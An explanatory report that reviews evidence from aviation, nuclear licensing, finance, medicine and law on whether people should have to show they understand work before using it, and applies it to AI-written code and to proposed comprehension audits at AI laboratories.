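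Showing people an explanation is easier than asking them for one, but it doesn't seem to work as well. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what must be true when a program runs. Adding plain-English explanations didn't help overall. An earlier study, reported in Communications of the ACM, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer even when it was wrong. In the web-game experiment, Balepur and colleagues let agent users inspect every edit and read a summary of what the agent had done, but those users understood their code less well than people who had written their own. Users who accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

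### Whether people would put up with it

People generally dislike being slowed down. In the gated group, 72% at first called the gate annoying or an obstacle. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Balepur's participants preferred agents even though they knew they understood the resulting code less well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports in its review of earlier research that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

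Annoyed people look for ways to get around the gate, so annoyance can matter even if employers require it. One of Sankaranarayanan's participants gave circular answers during the building task and then failed the repair. At work, people could paste the code into a second AI system and submit its explanation, and the gate couldn't detect this.

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept interruptions that would make consumers abandon a product. This is an opinion rather than a finding, though it is plausible because surgeons and pilots already use checklists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The hospital could, for example, require staff to explain changes to permissions before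 using them, but not changes to the colour of a button.

No published trial appears to have tested requiring professional programmers to explain AI-written code before using it. Oertel's 2026 experiment and Shen and Tamkin's both included professional developers, but neither had this requirement. Fogliato's study required radiologists to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but not to explain the AI's answer.

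These studies measured repaired faults, programming scores, and choices about meals or X-rays, not real accidents or security failures. Sankaranarayanan says that in early 2026 thousands of developers deployed personal AI agents with insecure settings they did not fully understand. He offers this as a parallel and has no evidence that having to explain the settings would have led the developers to change them.

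A company could test whether having to explain AI's work helps by requiring it of a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing how many changes each group later had to withdraw and how long each took to recover from a failure. Serious security failures are rare, so even a large company might see too few in a year to detect a difference between the groups. It could get an answer sooner by planting harmless faults in changes awaiting approval and counting how many each group caught.

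## What do licences and knowledge tests in other fields show?

Aviation, nuclear power, finance and medicine required people to show knowledge long before anyone worked with AI agents. Their tests differ in who sets them and what happens to people who fail.

| Who has to show knowledge | What they must show | Who tests them | How often | What happens if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
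| Airline pilots (US) | Written knowledge, spoken answers and flying | Government-approved examiners, then the airline's check pilots | Before certification, then at least yearly for captains | They can't fly in that role until they pass |
| Reactor operators (US) | Written knowledge, routine tasks and simulated emergencies | The nuclear regulator, then the plant | Before licensing, then every year in the simulator | They can't work the controls until they pass |
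| Retail investors (EU) | Knowledge and experience of a risky product | The firm selling it | Usually before they first trade that type of product | They get a warning and can usually carry on |
| Patients and research volunteers | An account of the information in their own words | The person who explained it | Whenever someone explains something important | They hear it again and have another try |

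### Airline pilots

Both pilots of an American airliner need an airline transport pilot certificate, which usually requires 1,500 hours of flying. The written test has 125 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%. An examiner then questions the candidate in person and watches them fly, often in a simulator, through problems such as an engine failure. Under the standard rules, captains take a simulator check every year and either another check or a simulator training session about six months later. A check pilot also watches them fly an ordinary route once a year.

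These checks do not catch everyone. In February 2009, an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. The captain had failed several flight tests during his career before passing them. When the stall warning went off, he pulled the nose up, the opposite of what pilots learn to do. Congress then required first officers to hold the same certificate as captains, and the government tightened its rules on stall training and rest. American airlines did not have another crash on that scale for almost 16 years, but so much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from testing.

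In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience and had spent most of their working lives supervising automation. They could still fly well by hand, although few practised without any automated help.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight once the researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

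The researchers also introduced faults in the instruments and turned off the alerts that would normally report them. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of 16 pilots let the aircraft come close to a stall. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest.

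Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults. An earlier experiment, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), supports this. In it, 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had rehearsed them, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies surprised them. A yearly check made up of predictable emergencies could therefore pass a pilot who would struggle in a real one.

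The 2014 experiment probably understates how well pilots perform on real flights, because the copilot was told not to point out problems. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weakness. However, the more often pilots said they thought about other things, the more navigation errors they tended to make. This may be because paying close attention to the automation preserves the skill, or because better pilots pay more attention.

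### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works the controls of a nuclear power plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) describes a written exam of 75 multiple-choice questions, with 25 more for senior operators, who supervise the others. The plant may write the questions, but the NRC must approve them. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* sets the pass mark at 80% and bars plant staff who know the questions from coaching the candidates.

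The practical test is more like what the hospital engineer would face after a leak. New operators carry out 15 short tasks while saying aloud what they are doing, and the examiner can ask follow-up questions. They may use the diagrams and procedures they would have at work, but must know certain emergency actions by heart. Nobody may give them technical help. If a candidate asks for the double-check that a colleague would normally provide, the examiner acknowledges the request without saying whether the action is right.

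Candidates then work as a crew through two or three simulated scenarios of an hour or more. Anyone who starts to make a mistake loses marks even if a colleague corrects it. If someone notices a colleague's mistake and lets it stand, the examiner may conclude that they agree with it.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they had misread how much water was in the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in their licensing exams. Yet their training had not prepared them for the accident. The exams seem to have measured what they covered reasonably well but left out something the operators needed.

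Today's exam had a pass rate of 97.1% between April 2022 and June 2024, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024). Candidates take it only after their plant has trained them and certified that they are ready. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten people who took it at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2011, whose class had begun preparing nearly two years earlier. The exam may do more good by making plants provide this training than by failing candidates.

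In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped a separate exam on fundamentals such as reactor physics and heat transfer, and moved a few of the questions into the main exam. Candidates who had taken the separate exam averaged 88% on these questions, and those who had not averaged 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate exam seems to have added little. However, each candidate answered only about seven of these questions, and the comparison covered scores, not accidents.

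In December 2022, operators who had qualified under the older exam rules started up a reactor faster than the plant's procedures allowed. The plant blamed them for not monitoring enough of their instruments. The NRC linked the event partly to knowledge of how reactors behave, but knowing which instruments matter does little to help operators who don't check them.

The same review found an exam question whose textbook answer was wrong for the plant, because the plant's sensors used a more complex circuit. The question came from a national question bank and asked what a temperature sensor would show in the control room if its circuit broke. Any hospital writing its own test should expect this problem, since a general question about access control could also have a different answer in the hospital's own software.

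A nuclear reactor operator's licence lasts six years. During that time, the regulations, as published by FindLaw, require operators to complete a retraining programme of up to 24 months, pass a written exam and take an annual operating test. Their employers run these tests. From 1987 to 1994, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also required every operator to pass one of its own exams during each licence term.

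Results improved while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was examining operators itself. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that 10 of the first 79 retraining programmes it evaluated were unsatisfactory, compared with 6 of the next 120. The pass rate for individual operators rose from 83% to 91%. Outside exams may have pushed plants to train people better, but the plants may also have learned what the NRC tended to ask. One industry representative said plants commonly rearranged crews for the exam, grouping operators whose six-year licences were about to expire.

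The NRC then replaced these exams with inspections of the plants' own training and testing. It had concluded that when operators performed badly, the cause was generally a weak training programme. In trial inspections, its staff had also found problems that the exams had missed. Vermont objected that the NRC had discovered the unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant through the exams. Illinois argued that without them, plants would have less reason to maintain good training. The NRC replied that inspectors would have found Vermont Yankee's problems too. It kept the power to examine operators at plants that gave cause for concern.

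The argument was about how best to find weak training and had little to do with accident rates. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that their rate could hardly have settled the question. Operators also work with automatic shutdown systems, detailed procedures and a supervisor in the room, all of which prevent accidents whether or not the exam does.

### Retail investors

Brokers' online tests for the public are much closer to a quick check before someone uses an AI tool. One example is the test for contracts for difference, which are bets on a price with a stake so small relative to the bet that a modest price move can wipe it out. European law requires the broker to ask what the customer knows about such products and whether they have traded them before. If the answers suggest that the product is not appropriate, the broker must warn the customer, who can normally go ahead anyway.

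The broker writes and marks this test, called an appropriateness test, and earns money only if the customer trades, so it wants the customer to pass. An airline also wants its pilots to pass, but it risks losing an aircraft if an incompetent pilot passes, while a broker may lose nothing when a customer loses money.

Most customers lost money despite these tests. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts trading contracts for difference typically lost money, depending on the country. It judged the existing protections inadequate, limited how much exposure customers could take on for a given stake, and temporarily banned the sale of binary options, a similar product, to the public. We can't judge from these figures whether the tests helped, because the losing accounts don't include people who failed a test and heeded the warning. To find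 out, researchers would have to compare similar customers who did and did not take a test.

People can quickly pass a short test by guessing and retaking it. Suppose a broker asks five true-or-false questions and requires four correct answers. Someone who guesses every answer has a 19% chance of passing. With new questions each time, they have about a 65% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the broker repeats the same questions and shows which answers were wrong, the guesser can be sure of passing by the second attempt.

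British rules try to stop customers from passing by guesswork. For several kinds of high-risk investment, including cryptocurrency since October 2023, a new customer must pass a test before buying in response to a firm's offer. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to ask different questions on each attempt and to avoid yes-or-no questions. After a second failure, the customer must wait at least 24 hours before trying again. The wait slows down guessing, but it also gives customers enough time to find the answers online.

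Better evidence about coaching and memorised answers comes from outside finance. In a 2007 review of 50 studies of mental ability tests, John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who retook a test scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The gain was larger when they had coaching or saw the same questions again.

American pilots could once see all the questions for their written exams in advance. In *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests: Learning or Rote Memorization?* (2004), NASA researchers gave 48 student pilots a mix of published questions, altered versions of them and new ones. The students did significantly worse on some of the altered or new types, so good scores on the familiar questions had overstated what some of them knew. If an AI company gave a million users the same quiz, the answers would probably circulate within days.

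### Patients and research volunteers

In teach-back, a nurse might explain how to use an inhaler, then ask the patient to describe in their own words what they will do at home. If the patient leaves out a step, the nurse explains it differently and asks again. The nurse treats a wrong answer as a fault in the explanation, not the patient, so patients have little reason to hide their confusion.

Some medical research uses a stricter knowledge test. The HIV Vaccine Trials Network, which runs vaccine studies in several countries, has volunteers complete a questionnaire about the study before their first injection. They must then show in conversation that they understand anything they got wrong. Volunteers can't join until they understand the study, but the researchers must also help them understand it.

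Asking people to repeat information improves their comprehension scores, though sometimes only slightly. In 2010 Aaron Fink and colleagues published a randomized trial with 575 surgical patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat back what they had agreed to scored about 71% on a comprehension test, and the others scored 68%.

A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel covered trials of ways to help research volunteers understand what they were joining. All five trials that tested people and corrected their mistakes reported significantly better understanding. However, Flory and Emanuel warned that these improvements may have reflected memorised answers rather than understanding. Longer conversations with a member of staff also helped in three of five trials of that approach. This result may be more trustworthy because the staff were not just going over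 the test questions.

Evidence that teach-back improves health is weaker. A 2016 review by Ha Dinh and colleagues of 12 studies of people with chronic diseases found that patients generally knew more and followed their treatment better, but the effect on hospital readmissions was inconsistent. Michelle White and colleagues (2013) followed 276 older patients with heart failure and found no significant difference in 30-day readmissions between those who answered teach-back questions correctly and those who did not. One possible reason is that some patients understand the advice but can't follow it, for example because they can't afford food with less salt.

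Teach-back combines a test with a second explanation and more of the nurse's time, so when patients do better, the test may not be the only cause. The Explanation Gate also combined a test with help, giving people hints after a poor answer. This combination may suit a hospital that wants its engineers to understand the permission system. It is less suitable for keeping people out, because almost everyone eventually passes.

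### Do better scores go with less harm?

Two other groups provide stronger evidence about harm, because there are enough of them, and enough goes wrong, for researchers to count.

In 2002 Britain added a hazard perception test to its driving exam. Learners watch film of a road and respond as soon as they see a danger developing. The Cohort II study surveyed new drivers before and after the change. In their first year, those who had taken the new test reported about 11% fewer accidents that happened on public roads, at more than low speed, and for which they accepted some blame. The study relied on drivers' own reports, and the estimate was imprecise. Learners also practised for the test, so the benefit may have come from practice. Still, this is one of the few cases where researchers could compare people who qualified with a particular test and people who qualified without it.

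Researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with what happened to their patients. Bradley Gray and colleagues (2024) examined about 455,000 hospital stays of patients treated by newly qualified American internists. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter of the certification exam were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict deaths in this way.

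This suggests that an exam can detect something important that colleagues miss. It does not show that taking the exam made anyone a safer doctor, or that a higher pass mark would save lives. Doctors with high scores might have been just as good without an exam, and if a higher pass mark meant that fewer doctors qualified, some patients would wait longer for care. Medical exams also cover years of study, so this evidence is weaker support for a ten-question quiz about an AI tool.

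### What carries over to work with AI

Simulated failures look like the most useful thing to borrow. The hospital could keep a copy of its permission system, break the copy in ways the engineers have not rehearsed, and ask them to find the cause without the agent. The pilots in Casner's simulator almost always noticed that something was wrong, so a test that only required noticing a problem would have passed nearly all of them. The hospital should also check whether engineers consult a second source and contain the damage. Like the nuclear examiners, it could refuse to confirm whether an action is right.

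It also matters who runs the test. An outside body could inspect the hospital's training and tests rather than examine each engineer itself, as the NRC has done since 1994. That would be cheaper than testing everyone, and it would make the hospital responsible when many people fail. The investor tests show the risk of leaving everything to a company that profits when people pass. An AI company that sold access by subscription would have much the same incentive as the broker.

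Other parts of these systems would be hard to copy. The pilots in the 2014 experiment flew the Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, so examiners had had decades to work out what its pilots needed to know. But a company with a new type of reactor may have to set up its own examination programme and ask the NRC for exemptions from rules written for existing plants.

Even in a stable field, changing an exam can take years. In 2024, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General found gaps in the examination standards, and it reports that NRC staff aimed to publish a draft fixing them by the end of June 2028. An unrelated presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise all its regulations, which may change that timetable. An AI coding agent may go through several versions before a committee agrees on exam questions about the first.

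An employer can avoid part of this problem by testing people on the system they are protecting instead of the AI tool they are using. The hospital's staff roles and wards change slowly and matter whichever agent writes the code, so questions about them could remain useful for years with occasional updates. Questions about where the agent tends to make mistakes would need replacing much sooner.

This does not help much with training frontier models, because the models themselves are also poorly understood. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nuclear operators and similar professionals have to understand engineered systems with well-established theoretical principles. Nobody can yet explain a large AI model's behaviour in the same way from its code and parameters. An examiner could ask a researcher what they changed, what they expected to happen and what result would make them stop. But for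 some questions about why the model behaves as it does, the examiner would have no known answer to mark against.

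## Which rules already require people to understand AI-assisted work?

Many of the rules that now govern AI-assisted work are training rules, which require an organisation to teach its staff something, or approval rules, which require a particular person to sign off the work. Few are demonstration rules, which require people to show that they understand the work, as pilots and reactor operators must do to get a licence.

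In the hospital, a training rule would require the engineer to take a course about AI agents, and an approval rule would require a senior colleague to sign off on the new permission code. The hospital could follow both rules and still release the change without anyone knowing that it opened access to the psychiatric notes. A demonstration rule would block the release until the engineer had answered questions about the change.

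### The EU AI Act

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal with what people should know about the AI they use at work. They apply to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewording them.

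| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from | Test of staff? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | No |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | No |
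| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 | No |

Article 4 is a training rule. Its original wording required companies to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Even under that wording, companies had no duty to measure what employees knew, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers about the article. *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, similarly advised companies to keep records of their training but said they did not need formal certification.

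Under the new text, companies only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers explained in the preamble that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would especially burden smaller ones. The hospital could probably comply by offering the engineer a suitable course, even if the engineer learned little from it.

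interface, a European think tank, argues for almost the opposite. It wants what workers must know about AI to depend on how much they use it and how serious the consequences are, and it wants employers to measure that knowledge. Its framework has three tiers, starting with a baseline for everyone, including contractors.

Article 14 comes closest to describing what an understanding requirement would cover. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to reach its users in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. An examiner could turn most of this list into questions.

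But the duty is to enable people to understand, and it falls on the company that designs the system. A provider could supply clear instructions, a readable display and a stop button, and the overseer might still never read the instructions. The list also mostly covers understanding the system in general, rather than a particular piece of its work.

The Act has a stricter approval rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The people who verify a match don't have to explain how they reached their conclusion.

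The European Commission's *Article 26* is stricter than Article 4 because it requires the overseer to be competent. A hospital that put an untrained clerk in charge of diagnostic software would break the rule even if it had offered the clerk a course. The hospital still decides who is competent, and could rely on a job title or years of experience. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these may eventually explain how an employer should judge competence.

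Articles 14 and 26 will also leave out much of the work for which people have proposed understanding requirements. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and its list of high-risk uses does not include writing a hospital's software. Only Article 4 would therefore probably apply to the engineer, or to a scientist who asked a general chatbot to help plan an experiment with a pathogen. The Act places separate duties on companies that train frontier models, but these duties concern documentation and risk rather than what staff understand.

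The new duties also won't cover many older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

A less prominent part of the Omnibus could expose staff to questioning by inspectors. The AI Office, an EU body, supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors may enter the company's premises, ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers. If the answers are incomplete or incorrect, the Office can impose daily penalties on the company until the Office receives better ones. Such questioning could reveal that nobody can explain a system, as could the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose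 for AI laboratories. But the European Union does not require staff to pass such questioning before they start work.

### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

Formal Opinion 512, issued by the American Bar Association's ethics committee in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing professional duty of competence applies to generative AI. Lawyers need not become experts in the technology, but they must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and cannot do, or get help from someone who does. They must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

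The opinion includes a training rule, under which law firm managers should set policies on AI and make sure staff know them. Otherwise, it gives lawyers a duty to understand but doesn't require them to demonstrate that understanding. The opinion is also only advisory. State courts and bar authorities enforce their own versions of the rules, and they usually learn of a lawyer's use of AI only when something has gone wrong.

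American federal courts have an older approval rule. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking whether the decisions existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had made matters worse by continuing to defend the decisions after the court and their opponents questioned them.

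Other judges have punished people who signed without reading. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer in a Wyoming case used his firm's AI tool to draft a filing that cited invented decisions. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing and they had not checked it. Later that year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers enough, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case.

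These lawyers had all passed a bar exam, and Schwartz had practised for about 30 years. They could have found the problem by looking up the cases, so their failure was more like the radiologists' automation bias than a lack of knowledge. A test of legal understanding would probably not have helped much. But a judge who asked LoDuca to summarise one of the decisions before accepting the filing would have discovered the problem at once.

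The threat of punishment has not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 court decisions from many countries about such material. We can't tell from this number whether sanctions work, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown and nobody knows how many more would have filed unchecked work if there were no sanctions. Courts mostly catch invented cases, which an opponent can find in a few minutes. It would be much harder to detect a lawyer who cited real decisions without understanding them.

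### Amazon's approval rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer to sign off every change they made with AI, according to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon's engineers already reviewed one another's code, but AI-assisted changes had not needed separate approval.

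The rule followed a series of outages. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff in an email that the availability of Amazon's site had "not been good recently". An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with wide impact and linked them to changes made with generative AI. The briefing also mentioned new uses of AI for which Amazon had not fully established good practices.

Amazon publicly disputed the newspaper's account of AI's role. It said that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon had earlier blamed an outage in its cloud business on misconfigured access permissions, although an AI coding tool had been involved there too. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement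 because they have only leaked excerpts and the company's statements.

If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a senior engineer who only read the code might have missed the mistake. To catch it, they would have needed to ask the junior engineer why the change was necessary and where the advice had come from. Some senior engineers surely ask such questions, but the rule as reported requires only their approval. It doesn't require the person who made the change to explain it, or the senior engineer to show that they understand it. Amazon has not published figures showing whether outages fell afterwards.

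Software organisations disagree about whether people should review AI-written code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every proposed change. StrongDM, a software company, instead tells its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

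### Open-source projects

Demonstration rules are easier to find in open-source software. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and the maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. AI lets strangers produce changes much faster than maintainers can read them, so several projects now expect contributors to understand what they submit. The table compares the rules that three projects had adopted by early 2026. Linux and LLVM (a set of tools for building programming languages) are among the largest open-source projects. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, is smaller but has a stricter rule.

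| Project | What contributors must be able to do | How maintainers can check | What can happen if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Understand and defend everything they submit | Ask for a fuller explanation | Maintainers reject the work without a detailed review |
| LLVM | Review AI output themselves and answer questions about it | Ask questions during ordinary code review | Maintainers ask for a better case for the change, and moderators can lock the discussion |
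| Ghostty | Explain the change, and how it affects the rest of the program, without AI | Make newcomers describe their plan in their own words before they submit code | Maintainers close the submission and can ban people who keep breaking the rules |

Of the three, Ghostty's policy most clearly requires contributors to understand their work. They can learn about their change by questioning an AI agent for as long as they like, but they must then be able to explain it without one.

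The Linux kernel also requires each contributor to add a signed statement to their change, and an AI agent may not sign for them. Contributors sign mainly to certify that they have the legal right to submit the code, so this rule tests their understanding less than the separate expectation that they can defend their work.

None of these projects questions every contributor. Maintainers ask questions when a change is important or something about it looks wrong, so a contributor who submits a neat, plausible change may never have to explain it. Discussions also take place in writing online, so Ghostty has no reliable way to check that contributors explain their changes without help.

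Maintainers have an advantage over most employers because they have no obligation to strangers and can ignore a change that its author can't explain. A hospital manager who rejected an urgent repair because the technician couldn't explain it would still have to find someone else to do it.

There is little evidence on how well the policies work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites research linking AI policies in open-source projects to more disclosure of AI use and longer exchanges during review. Neither result shows that fewer faults get through. The exchanges could be longer because maintainers are asking contributors to explain more, or because the changes are worse or harder to follow.

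### What reviewers say they want

The same paper, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Each answered matching questions about changes they considered mainly human-written and changes they considered mainly AI-written. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written changes less, and 61% said they would need more evidence before approving them.

| Answer | For AI-written changes | For human-written changes |
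| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence | 55.2% | 28.5% |
| They would block approval if they were still uncertain | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| Unclear ownership would make them pause the review | 29.3% | 14.6% |

The reviewers also less often treated test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes. They put more priority on inspecting the tests, running the code on their own computers and checking how it fitted the rest of the project. When the logic was complicated, they more often rewrote part of it themselves as a check.

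Most of these answers concern the reviewer's own understanding. Reviewers also cared about the person who submitted the change, and they put more emphasis on that person's skill in directing the AI. But more than half wanted to work through the important cases themselves. A rule that tested only the person submitting the change would leave these reviewers with much of the same work, although a good explanation might help them do it faster.

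The survey measured what people said they would do. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which the paper cites, gives a reason to doubt that they always do it. The experiment asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code, and varied whether the label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. The label made no statistically supported difference. Developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is when careful reasoning matters most. The experiment tested single revisions rather than whole changes to a real project, so it does not directly contradict the survey. The paper also cites studies of public projects in which many changes submitted by AI agents received no human review.

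Approval rules work only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to judge the work. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Reviewers complained of more and larger changes, and of developers who did not take proper care of the code that AI had helped them write. Interviewees said this could lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Some reported changes were more encouraging. Of those asked, 71% said they now concentrated more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. About 9% of the people invited took part, so developers with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

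Half of those asked said code review had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. This could eventually weaken approval rules like Amazon's, because junior engineers have traditionally learned to review well partly by reviewing other people's code.

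## Could AI laboratories be made to stop work their staff cannot explain?

The companies that build AI agents use them to write most of their code and to help train the next model. A mistake in that work can pass into the model, where people may never notice it and could correct it only by retraining. To address this, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026, which would pause work that the people responsible can't explain to an independent auditor.

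### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 80% for OpenAI and 75% of new code for Google. Google says its engineers approve what the AI writes.

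All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic published its own in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or show how much of Claude's code went into use without a person changing it. Anthropic also warns in the filing that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal measurements. In *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects to OpenAI's figure because code can pass its tests without being correct, secure or easy to maintain.

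AI does a growing share of the research too. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person could do this without understanding the work.

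Some outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. It measured speed and did not test how well anyone understood the work.

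Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at the code, and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An OpenAI developer known as roon wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. In January 2026 he had predicted that many programmers would soon admit they did not fully understand the code they submitted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*. He expected the resulting failures to be harder to diagnose, but thought people would still fix them eventually. These few remarks cannot show how common the problem is.

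### What the auditors would do

Bodkin and colleagues start from Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold and add a procedure for checking it and consequences for falling short.

Suppose three people at an AI laboratory direct agents to rewrite the filter that selects a new model's training documents, then accept the result. Bodkin and colleagues would treat the whole job as one contribution, even if hundreds of agents had worked on it, and hold the three people responsible for all of it.

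The auditors would ideally come from outside the laboratory and work inside it for months, with access to its code, plans and experiments. They might choose the filter at random, because it is important or new, or because reviewers have been leaving fewer comments on the team's work. They then study the filter's design, code, test results and history without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about it but have to know it well enough to run the meeting themselves. If the records already suggest that the team understood its work, or the risk is low, the auditors can stop there and explain why in a short report, unless they selected the work at random.

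The team learns of the audit only after this preparation. The laboratory proposes who should attend, and the auditors can call in anyone else who did an important part of the work. The meeting must happen before people have time to fill gaps in their knowledge, although Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that is. If the laboratory misses the deadline, the filter goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

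The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check that they understood them, and ask follow-up questions. They want to know what the team understood when it approved the filter, so team members must say if they learned something later. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of the three members must be able to answer.

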